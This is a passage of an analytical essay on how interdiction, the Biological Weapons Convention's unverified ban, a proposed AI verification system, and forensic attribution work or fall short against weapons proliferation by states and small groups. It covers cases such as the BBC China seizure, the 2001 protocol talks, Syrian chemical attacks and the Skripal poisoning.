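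A 2005 protocol to the SUA ("suppression of unlawful acts") Convention, the main treaty on crimes against shipping, extends similar rules to more countries. Its parties must criminalize transporting these weapons by sea, and it sets out a procedure for asking a flag state's consent to board its ships. A state that hasn't joined the protocol has no duty to answer such requests.

Security Council sanctions did more to close the gap that the So San exposed, because they can make the cargo illegal. Since 2006 the Council has banned North Korea from exporting missiles. Later resolutions on North Korea and Iran call on governments to inspect suspicious ships and require them to seize any banned goods they find. But under these resolutions, searches on the high seas still generally need the flag state's consent. The United States also wanted Resolution 1540, which applies to all countries, to call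 for interdiction. China objected, and the final text calls only for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking".

### The BBC China

The best-known interdiction avoided these problems because the shipowner cooperated. In late September 2003, American and British intelligence services discovered that a German-owned freighter, the BBC China, was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from Khan's network to Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*.

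The Americans contacted the German government and the shipping company, which agreed to divert the ship after it passed through the Suez Canal. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reported that a US Navy vessel escorted it to port. At Taranto, in southern Italy, agents found and removed the parts, which weren't on the manifest.

The interception stopped only part of the supply. The seized cargo was the fourth shipment from the network's Malaysian factory, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*. The authorities who seized the BBC China's cargo missed another load of centrifuge parts, from Turkey, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to an IAEA document reported by Business Recorder. Libya had promised to disarm by then, and it reported the delivery to the inspectors.

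### Who deserves the credit?

American officials repeatedly credited the Proliferation Security Initiative with the seizure. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the Initiative had "proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. But *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (Boese 2005) reports that John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, called the operation "separate" and said it had grown out of earlier efforts to track Khan's network. A foreign official who knew about the operation agreed. Rice was still calling the seizure a success of the Initiative in late May 2005, but at an anniversary event a few days later she said only that the Initiative had provided the "framework for action".

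Wolf's account is more convincing. The Initiative was only about four months old, Germany had stopped such shipments before it existed, and officials could contact a German company without a new agreement. Working relationships between the governments may have helped, but intelligence on Khan made the operation possible.

John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said the ship's seizure had a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in persuading Libya to give up its weapons. Libya did let American experts in only after the ship was stopped, and it announced in December 2003 that it would disarm.

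But Libya wanted sanctions lifted, and the plant it was giving up was still mostly in boxes. It had also been in secret talks about its weapons for six months before the seizure, according to Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004), so the seizure can't explain why it began negotiating. The seizure may well explain why Libya admitted so much, since hiding the centrifuge program had become pointless.

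### Successes nobody can count

Rice claimed 11 successful efforts in the nine months to May 2005. Another official, Robert Joseph, reported about two dozen between April 2005 and April 2006, and in July 2006 he credited the Initiative with helping to stop more than 30 shipments. He said these included goods for Iran's missile program and, for its nuclear program, equipment related to heavy water, which some reactors use. Neither official gave enough detail for outsiders to check the totals.

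Supporters say that publicity would expose informants and show smugglers how they were caught. Governments that help quietly might also stop helping if their role became public. Hansard (2004) records that Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, withheld details of the BBC China operation from Parliament even after newspapers had reported the seizure. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, and some of the hidden successes are probably real. But American officials discussed only one success freely, and a former colleague disputed who should get the credit for it, so their undisclosed cases deserve some caution too.

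Stephen Rademaker, a State Department official, rejected counting seizures as a measure. He told Boese that life had become "much more complicated" for smugglers. That may be true, since a smuggler who has to avoid certain ports and flags pays more and takes longer, but the number of seizures can't show it. Thirty seizures would be impressive out of 40 shipments but almost irrelevant out of 3,000. A rising number could also mean that smuggling had increased, or that intelligence had improved for other reasons.

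### Exercises and boardings in 2025 and 2026

The Initiative still holds regular exercises. In December 2025, experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo while ships practiced off the nearby Boso Peninsula, according to the *APER Joint Statement* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. VOA's *뉴질랜드서 30개국 ‘대량살상무기 확산 차단 훈련’…대북 제재 결의 이행 강조* (2026) reported that 150 experts from 30 countries went to Auckland in November 2026. New Zealand's navy practiced stopping a suspicious ship in the harbour, and officials then rehearsed what to do with it in port.

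Real boardings in the same period were mostly American operations against Iran. In November 2025 a US special operations team boarded a ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka, confiscated Chinese goods believed to be bound for Iran's military and let the ship go, according to TRT World's *US forces intercept ship, seize cargo destined for Iran from China* (2025). The goods reportedly included gyroscopes that could make missiles more accurate. UN sanctions on Iran had taken effect again two months earlier.

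That autumn, four sanctioned ships also carried 2,000 tons of a missile fuel ingredient from China to Iran, according to European intelligence sources cited in The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025). It was enough for about 500 missiles. The ships and their route were known, but no government was both willing and legally able to stop them.

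During its war with Iran, the United States has blockaded the country, and the US Navy has claimed a "belligerent right to visit and search" ships suspected of heading for Iranian territory. The Straits Times' *Seized Iranian ship likely carrying equipment deemed dual-use by US, sources say* describes the seizure of the container ship Touska in April 2026. Between the blockade's resumption and late November, US forces turned back 158 vessels and disabled six, though at least one tanker seemed to have slipped through, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Disables Chinese-Owned Bulker Running the Iran Blockade* (2026). A blockade can stop far more than the Initiative does, but it also stops ordinary trade and requires a war with a country that has a coastline.

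Governments mostly watch ships suspected of breaking sanctions on North Korea. A New Zealand frigate sent to report suspects covered 180,000 square nautical miles on a patrol in 2026, monitored seven ships and broadcast 60 warnings by radio, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance*. Imposing sanctions on ships can also be slow. In May 2026 the United States and its partners complained that a UN committee still hadn't acted on seven ships proposed for sanctions the previous December, elbalad.news reported.

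### One parcel from a small group

Authorities can intercept a shipment only if there is a physical cargo, a route and a tip-off. When the shipper is a small group, the legal authority to search is often the easiest part. Such a group has no warships or state airline, so its goods would travel by ordinary courier or container. Customs officers can open these when they reach a port or airport, but they would struggle to know which ones to open.

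Suppose intelligence services hear about one dangerous shipment in five and search 80% of those, stopping 16% of all shipments. New boarding agreements that let them search every ship they heard about would raise that to only 20%. A state's program can produce many tips because it buys for years through agents whom the services get to know. A small group might send a single parcel, which gives the services fewer chances to hear about it.

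In case A, where the weapon needs a scarce material, the group has to move that material from the thief or seller to its workshop. Interdiction has its best chance against a small group during this move, because the owner may have reported a theft and radiation detectors at borders can sometimes find the material without a tip. But the amount could fit in a car, and it might never cross a border if the theft and the workshop are in the same country. Stopping it would then depend more on road police than on navies.

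In case B, where the weapon needs traceable goods, a seller can say what was shipped, to whom and by which courier. If the seller becomes suspicious only after sending a package, police could still stop it, or let it arrive and arrest whoever collects it. This depends on the seller alerting them within a day or two. Without a report, the package looks like thousands of legitimate ones.

In case C, a group can download instructions, buy ordinary goods nearby and make the rest on site, so there is no suspicious cargo to stop. The Initiative's members recognize part of this problem. Their 2025 statement in Tokyo lists "intangible technology transfers" among the practices they need to address, and the Proliferation Security Initiative (2023) named 3D printing and artificial intelligence as new challenges. The only thing left to intercept might be the finished weapon on its way to the target,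 which could be a few streets away if the group lives in the city it wants to attack.

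## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention have no inspectors?

Customs officers and navies need leads on which cargo to stop. International inspectors can provide some of these for nuclear and chemical weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A handful of people in Geneva collect its paperwork and organize its meetings, while the chemical treaty's organization in The Hague employs about 500.

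Governments left inspection out of the treaty in 1972. They later spent almost a decade trying to add it, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

### What the treaty bans

The great powers agreed early to ban biological weapons because they didn't think they needed them. President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons in November 1969, after advisers told him that germs were slow and unpredictable in battle and that nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory. Since the weapons seemed to have little military value, the Americans accepted a ban that nobody could check. A year after signing the convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, its secret weapons organization.

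The treaty now has 189 members, according to Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. These are its main articles.

| Article | What members promise |
|---|---|
| I | Never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons |
| II | To destroy existing stocks or convert them to peaceful use |
| III | Not to pass the weapons to anyone, or help any state make them |
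| IV | To ban and prevent the weapons on their own territory |
| V | To consult one another about problems |
| VI | To cooperate if the UN Security Council investigates a complaint |
| VII | To help a member that a violation has put in danger |
| X | To share biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes |

Under Article I, members may not have germs or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

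The drafters didn't rely on a list, so the ban already covers germs that nobody has made yet. Export-control officials, by contrast, would have to find out about a destructive discovery before they could list it. But without a list, an inspector would have to judge what a culture is for, which is much harder than identifying it.

### How members can check on each other

A member that suspects a violation can call a consultative meeting under Article V. In 1997 Cuba used one to accuse the United States of dropping a crop-eating insect from an aircraft, and the meeting couldn't settle the matter. In 2022 Russia called another to accuse the United States and Ukraine of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes this accusation as disinformation. Russia then made the first complaint to the Security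 Council under Article VI. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and ten countries abstained.

The accusation in this case was weak, but a strong one could fail in the same way, because any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

Members have also filed annual reports since 1987. These "confidence-building measures" cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programs, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks, relevant laws and past weapons work. Filing isn't legally required, and no more than half of the members filed in any year until 2021, according to *BWC confidence building measures*.

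According to a briefing by the treaty's support unit, a record 113 members reported in 2024, about 60% of the total, and 102 had done so by mid-August 2025. The number that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 (United Nations, 2025).

Members made only about 35% of the 2025 reports public. All members can read each other's reports, but few seem to. When the unit polled about 60 of the officials who handle the reports, 29% said they never looked at other countries' reports and only 7% said they did so regularly.

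The head of the unit told members that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". The Soviet Union filed these reports in the late 1980s while running Biopreparat.

### The attempt to add inspectors

In September 1991, a few months after the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's weapons, the convention's members asked government experts whether it was technically possible to check compliance. The group, known as VEREX (for "verification experts"), met four times in 1992 and 1993. It studied 21 possible measures, such as monitoring scientific publications, taking satellite pictures, interviewing staff, taking samples, and stationing inspectors permanently at a plant. The experts considered whether each measure could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would endanger commercial secrets.

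VEREX concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could increase confidence that members were obeying the treaty. For example, a country's declaration about a vaccine plant could be false, and an inspector without a declaration would have nothing to compare the plant with. But if the country declares that the plant makes 10,000 doses a year, an inspector who visits can ask why it has equipment for ten million.

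A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to negotiate a legally binding protocol. It began work in January 1995 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. The early drafts were full of square brackets, which diplomats put around words they haven't agreed on. In a working text of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), one sentence about first declarations had brackets around the body that would receive the declarations, the number of days allowed and the word "verification".

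In March 2001 Tóth produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required each member to declare its biodefence programs, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other sites that worked with listed germs. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of these sites with about two weeks' notice, and the host government would have controlled what they saw. Members could also have asked for an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or of a particular site, including an undeclared one, though a site investigation would have required a majority vote of an executive council. A new organization, modeled on the one for chemical weapons, would have run the system.

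### The American refusal

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States couldn't support the draft and that further changes wouldn't fix it. He argued that it would neither catch nor deter countries that cheated, and would put American defense work and company secrets at risk.

A rough calculation supports his first argument. Suppose the members had declared 2,000 sites and inspectors had made 100 random visits a year. A state hiding weapons work at a declared site would have had a 5% chance of a visit there each year. If inspectors noticed something wrong on one visit in five, the state's chance of being caught would have been 1% a year, or about 10% over ten years. Random visits would never have caught work at an undeclared site.

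The draft's supporters, including Britain and most of the European Union, replied that nobody expected random visits to uncover a secret program. They said the visits would give governments a reason to keep their declarations accurate, while investigations would deal with suspicions raised by intelligence. A cheating government would have to keep a false story consistent for years in front of trained visitors. They also pointed out that the United States, which now called the visits too weak, had helped weaken them during the negotiations.

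American drug companies worried that inspections would expose trade secrets, because a competitor could learn a lot from a production strain or a look at the equipment. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Russian teams toured Pfizer plants, and the visits reportedly hardened the industry against inspections. The arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s without the Americans or British gaining access to Russia's military laboratories.

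The government also had secrets. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, journalists revealed that the Pentagon had bought ordinary commercial equipment, built a small germ-production plant in Nevada and grown harmless bacteria there, to see whether such a project would attract attention. The CIA had copied a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called both projects defensive and legal, but they would have been hard to explain to foreign inspectors.

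Meeting one of the two American objections would have strengthened the other. The draft protected secrets by letting the host decide what inspectors saw, which made the inspectors easier to deceive. Stricter visits would have caught more cheating but exposed more secrets. Mahley was right that the random visits would probably not have caught a determined cheat. His case against the investigations was weaker, because they would have given governments another way to pursue a good tip besides taking it to the Security Council.

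Other countries had objections too, and the American refusal let them avoid saying whether they would have signed. China, Iran and Pakistan were among those that wanted the protocol to restrict the Australia Group's export controls, which they saw as a breach of Article X. Russia wanted definitions and threshold quantities for germs, which others feared would create loopholes.

The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal halted the negotiations. That December, the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the convention's members suspended their review conference for a year.

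### How the chemical inspectors work

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same kind of general-purpose ban, but it also has lists of chemicals that determine where inspectors go. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and a country may have no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some peaceful uses. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts, including chloropicrin, a soil treatment that has been used as a battlefield weapon in Ukraine. A member must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and inspectors may visit if the site makes more than 200 tonnes.

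| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention | Draft protocol of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Compulsory | Voluntary reports | Compulsory |
| Routine inspections | Yes, about 240 a year in industry before the pandemic | None | Random visits to declared sites |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object | Only through the Security Council | Only if a majority of the council agreed |

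The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). Its inspectors watched eight countries destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, finishing in 2023. An inspectorate for biological weapons would not have had a comparable success, because no member of the Biological Weapons Convention admits to having a stockpile. It would have had only the harder task of finding hidden weapons.

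The chemical inspectors have struggled with that task too. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, gave an incomplete declaration and later used sarin again. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none ever has. A government that demands one risks finding nothing and facing a counter-demand, so even strong legal powers can go unused.

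In November 2026, Britain said that the norm against chemical weapons was under greater pressure than at any time since the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). It blamed states and non-state actors, and Russia above all.

### Why biology is harder to inspect

Chemical inspectors can look for large quantities, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, made from tonnes of ingredients, and a plant that uses too much of one chemical stands out. Bacteria multiply, so a biological weapons program can start from a single tube and doesn't need to keep a stockpile. The quantity thresholds for declaring chemicals therefore have no useful equivalent for biological agents.

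The equipment also reveals little about its purpose, because a fermenter can make vaccine, animal feed or a weapon. According to Fluegel, some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons program.

Staff can also sterilize a fermenter before inspectors arrive. Modern tests can find genetic traces that survive cleaning, but many dangerous germs also occur in nature or in medical laboratories. A trace of anthrax in a vaccine laboratory may not be evidence of weapons work. Companies resist sampling because the same test could reveal the design of a valuable organism.

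Inspection can still be useful. UN inspectors with sweeping powers got Iraq to admit its biological program, though it took them four years. No treaty negotiator has ever proposed giving inspectors such powers in every country.

### The talks in 2026

The members did not return to verification until 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference agreed to set up a working group. The United States had suggested one a year earlier (CBW Events, 2022). The group covers seven topics, including verification, voluntary reports, scientific advances and peaceful cooperation. It was supposed to finish in December 2025 but didn't. The following week, the members' annual meeting could not adopt its program of work, according to its official report (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025). Russia had objected, and about a dozen delegations spoke without explicitly supporting Russia (CBW Events, 2025).

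The BWC Working Group held its ninth session in Geneva on 17–21 August 2026. The analyst Richard Guthrie described it day by day in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The staff color the draft report green where delegations have agreed formally and yellow where they have agreed only informally. By the end of the session, 93.5% of the draft was green or yellow, but the agreed parts bind nobody unless the members accept the whole report.

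On the last day, delegations agreed on most of the topics for future talks on verification. They follow Article I, starting with banned activities, then agents and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. But the talks would take place in another working group, which would only discuss how to check compliance. Washington and Moscow disagree on the central point, whether any resulting measures should be legally binding. The American delegation raised questions about whether they could be, while Interfax (2026) reported in September that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, wanted a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism.

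The old dispute over export controls was even harder to resolve. Some countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters want to keep the final say. According to the United Nations transcript, delegates argued on the last morning over whether a sentence about national export rules should mention Article X. Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted the reference, which the United States, France and Germany opposed. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also singles out transfer controls as deeply contested.

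The chair set aside two more disputes, one over the extent to which new bodies should need consensus and the other over the powers of the annual meeting. Delegates also couldn't agree on who may pay into a fund for cooperation.

The group will hold its tenth and final session on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). It must report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about the December session but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates are already quietly discussing a move to a different forum. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

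Even with an agreement in December, inspectors would be years away. Nine years passed between the first VEREX meeting and Tóth's text. At that pace, talks that began after the 2027 conference would produce a draft around 2036, which governments would still have to ratify.

### An AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was surprising, because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

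Nobody in Washington published a plan, but Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno gave details on 15 December at a lunchtime event in Geneva. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), he suggested using AI to help countries complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for made-to-order DNA. He said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but didn't explain how. The Trench concludes that AI verification "was not a concrete concept in the President's mind".

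Fluegel thinks diplomats should use the opening anyway. He agrees that AI can't fill the gap alone but argues that a president's interest is rare enough to be worth building on, for example by offering AI tools to poorer countries that struggle with their reports. That was a reasonable hope in early December 2025, but by August 2026 the United States was again questioning legally binding measures.

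Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes software that could compare a country's report with its budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers, and point out changes such as a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. A person would review each lead, and the country concerned could answer before anyone took it further. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov made a similar inference when he noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals and guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb.

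The main weakness is the data. Most countries keep their reports closed to the public, so a system that used only public reports would mostly examine the countries with the least to hide. It would also more often flag rich countries that publish a lot than poor ones that publish little. Members could fix part of this by giving the system their restricted reports, but a government with a secret program would still leave that program out of its reports.

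AI could improve the present arrangement by helping countries file complete reports and giving others a reason to read them. But it would not give anyone the right to enter a building, as the 2001 draft would have.

### Small groups and the 2001 protocol

The protocol would have done little about small groups. Governments would have declared their own programs and large or specialized sites. A group in a rented room would have met none of the criteria for declaration, and its government couldn't have declared a laboratory it didn't know about.

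The draft protocol might have helped a little with insiders at declared laboratories. The FBI later blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, the kind of site the draft covered. But visitors checking whether a laboratory matched its declaration would have had no reason to suspect one employee. The draft's investigations of suspicious outbreaks could have been more useful, since they might have shown that an outbreak was deliberate.

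The alternatives that President George W. Bush proposed in November 2001 suited the threat from small groups better. He wanted every member to pass strict criminal laws against biological weapons, extradite suspects and improve security for dangerous germs. These measures would have been much less useful against a government that was cheating, because a government controls its own police and prosecutors.

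In case A, where a weapon needs a scarce, controlled material, inspection can work even in biology. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the virus. The World Health Organization inspects both regularly. But if someone could rebuild the virus from made-to-order DNA, guarding those two laboratories would no longer be enough, and smallpox would fall under case B.

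In case B, where a group needs traceable goods or services, an inspectorate could check that governments supervise suppliers, but the companies would still do the screening. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that current screening relies on lists of known germs, which are unsuitable for new ones, and suggests that AI could estimate whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous. AI screening may be the most useful part of the American proposal against small groups, and it doesn't need a change to the treaty.

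In case C, where ordinary goods are enough, inspectors would have nowhere in particular to go.

### What a ban without inspectors still does

Guthrie gives the Convention much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. Other explanations, such as the weapons' unreliability in battle and the appeal of nuclear weapons, are at least as plausible, but the ban has probably helped. No government now claims a right to have biological weapons, so one that wants them must keep its work secret, even from many of its own scientists. Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed Biopreparat, knew he was revealing a violation of a treaty his country had signed.

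The taboo can also make it harder for a small group to recruit a skilled biologist, and make colleagues more likely to report someone who seems to be working on a weapon. It does much less to restrain a person who works alone and wants to kill as many people as possible.

Article IV has a more direct effect on small groups, because it obliges governments to turn the ban into criminal law. Britain did so in 1974, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and the United States did so in 1990. In October 2001, after the anthrax letters, Congress also applied the general-purpose criterion to individuals, making it a crime to possess a germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify.

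With such a law, police can arrest someone for growing a dangerous germ without a peaceful reason, even if the germ is new and not on any list. They don't have to wait for an attack or prove that the suspect had chosen a target, but they still have to find the person. In a country without the law, police may have to wait until someone is hurt.

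## Can an attack be traced to its author, and does that deter?

After an attack, governments can still punish whoever was behind it, and fear of punishment may deter others. Both punishment and deterrence depend on attribution, which means establishing who made, supplied or used the weapon.

If a bomb destroys a port and nobody claims responsibility, investigators have to work out what the weapon was, where its material came from, and who decided to use it or hand it over. Other governments then have to believe them and be willing to punish the government responsible.

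Any of these four steps can fail. If the weapon is a disease, the outbreak may look natural. Several countries may make the same material, or a thief may have taken it without the owner's knowledge. An officer may have acted without orders. The guilty government may have a veto in the UN Security Council, or so many nuclear weapons that nobody dares to punish it. If each step had a 90% chance of success, the chance of punishment would be about 66%.

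### Tracing nuclear material

Nuclear forensics is laboratory work to find out where nuclear material came from and what has happened to it since. If police seize some before anyone uses it, scientists can examine its isotopes, impurities and age.

The isotopes in nuclear material show how it was made. Uranium that contains uranium-236 has almost certainly been in a reactor or been mixed with uranium that has. The proportion of plutonium-240 in plutonium rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, so it is low in weapons material and much higher in spent fuel from power plants. Impurities are traces of other elements left by the ore, chemicals or equipment. Scientists can also use radioactive decay to work out the material's age, which is the time since it was last purified, as inspectors did with North Korea's plutonium.

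Each measurement rules out some sources. If the uranium was last purified in 1975, it can't have come from a plant that opened in 1990. Tracing the material is harder after an explosion, because the blast mixes it with surrounding matter and creates new isotopes. Scientists can still infer the kind of material and some features of the weapon's design from the debris.

Investigators can identify the plant that made the material only if they have a library of samples or records to compare it with, just as police can identify a fingerprint only if they have the same print on file. Governments keep the composition of their weapons material secret, so any one country's library is bound to have gaps.

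The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) found that American scientists were still filling their databases. Their techniques had improved since 2010, but most parts of the nuclear forensics program were short of money. Several agencies shared the work, and each wanted to pay for the tests it needed but not for the laboratories. The committee also noted that good forensics may be needed to prevent retaliation against the wrong country.

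Even a good match between nuclear material and its source may not identify who was responsible. In 2011 a Moldovan lawyer was caught trying to sell highly enriched uranium, and analysis showed that it very likely came from Russia, according to Global Security Review. The analysis couldn't show who had taken it or whether any Russian official knew.

### Would a state give terrorists a bomb?

Governments have long worried that a hostile state might attack by secretly giving a nuclear weapon to terrorists. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that no sensible leader would do this, because the victim would find out who supplied it. A leader would have reason to hand over a bomb only if he feared retaliation and expected to stay anonymous, since a leader who didn't fear retaliation could attack directly.

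There has never been a nuclear terrorist attack, so Lieber and Press studied conventional ones. According to The Wilson Quarterly, they used a database of more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008 and counted how often the attackers were identified.

| Attacks | Share traced to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| 0–4 people killed | 40% |
| 100 or more killed | 73% |
| 10 or more killed, in the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

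They then asked how hard it would be to trace the group to its sponsor. A state would trust a nuclear weapon only to a professional group that it knew well, which would make the connection easier to find. Few countries sponsor terrorists, most groups have one or two sponsors, and in 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

The Belfer Center policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* credits phone intercepts, informants, routine police work and tips from allies with past successes in tracing attacks. It argues that the debate in Washington focuses too much on gaps in nuclear forensics, and that officials who complain about those gaps in public may encourage an enemy to try an anonymous attack.

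Their argument is convincing about a deliberate gift from a government, but the figures are less reassuring than they look. About a quarter of the deadliest attacks worldwide went unsolved. The 97% rests on only 37 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. Groups also often claim their attacks, which makes them easy to identify. In comments under *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), the pair's summary for a political science blog, Press answered that the United States had firmly blamed al-Qaeda for the attacks of 11 September 2001 well before the group claimed them.

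*New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2013) objects that terrorists are more likely to steal nuclear material than to be given it by a state. It puts the world's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 1.39 million kg. The 25 kg that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb is less than 0.002 percent of that. A government might not notice a loss that small, and it can't be deterred from a loss it doesn't know about.

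Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, points out that a supplier may also act without his government, citing A. Q. Khan. A guilty government could then blame a rogue officer. Press replies that no adviser would dare propose this to a leader, since the country's survival would depend on its enemies' mercy.

That is a good answer for a leader who planned the attack, but it doesn't help with a real Khan. After Khan was exposed, the United States chose not to punish Pakistan, according to *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak, 2016). American officials needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and wanted to learn what Khan had sold. They would presumably have been far less forgiving if one of his customers had destroyed a city.

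### Naming the users of chemical weapons

In Syria, investigators often knew that a chemical weapon had been used long before any international body could identify the attacker. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish only whether an attack had occurred. A joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations, which could assign blame, found that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin in April 2017 and chlorine repeatedly, and that the Islamic State had used mustard gas, as recounted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the joint team's mandate.

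OPCW members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting to give the organization the power to name perpetrators itself. Its Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. These are four of the attacks it has attributed.

| Attack | User named by the team | Time from attack to finding |
|---|---|---|
| Marea, September 2015 | Islamic State, with mustard gas | More than eight years |
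| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Syrian air force, with chlorine | More than nine years |
| Ltamenah, March 2017 | Syrian air force, with sarin and chlorine | Three years |
| Douma, April 2018 | Syrian air force, with chlorine | Nearly five years |

The findings can be very specific. For one of the Ltamenah attacks, the team identified the type of aircraft, its brigade, the airfield it left from and the bomb it dropped, according to Al-Bab (2020). In Marea, the team worked partly by elimination. Arab News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Daesh for 2015 Syria attack* reports that the team traced the shells to territory held by the Islamic State and concluded that "no other entity" had the means, motives and capabilities. Elimination works when a war has only a few armed parties and each holds known territory.

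The governments that blamed Syria acted before these reports came out. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase days after the sarin attack of April 2017, and it struck again with Britain and France after the attack on Douma a year later. The first strike didn't stop Syria from using chlorine. Reported chemical attacks became much rarer after the second, but by then President Bashar al-Assad had also won back most of the territory he wanted, so it's hard to say whether the strike or his military gains mattered more.

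For years the findings led to no trials. The team couldn't enter the country until Assad fell in December 2024, and a member first visited in February 2025 (OPCW, 2026). A year and a half after his fall, SNHR (2026), a Syrian human rights network, said the evidence still hadn't led to criminal prosecutions.

In May 2026, Syria's new government said it was holding 18 chemical weapons suspects (Al-Bab, *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts*, 2026). Several had been major generals, and at least four were already under European, British or American sanctions, Hit 96.7 reported. The same month, inspectors disclosed that they had found undeclared bombs of the type used at Ltamenah (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). Patiently recording who did what can therefore matter a great deal, but in Syria it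 mattered only after the government had lost power.

Britain solved the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury much faster. Attackers put a Novichok nerve agent on the former Russian spy's front door in March 2018. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison. British police used camera footage, travel records and traces of the agent in a London hotel room to identify two Russian military intelligence officers, and prosecutors charged them that September. The OPCW confirmed what the chemical was but didn't say who had used it.

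More than 20 countries expelled over 100 Russian diplomats after the Salisbury attack. Russia denied involvement and doesn't extradite its citizens, so nobody has stood trial. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorized the attack. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent from the same family, and Western governments blamed the Russian state. The expulsions evidently weren't enough to prevent another poisoning, and Russia's nuclear weapons and Security Council veto ruled out most harsher penalties.

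### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The letters killed five people and sickened 17. FBI agents and postal inspectors conducted 9,100 interviews on six continents, according to the Harvard National Security Journal (2010), and took more than eight years to close the case.

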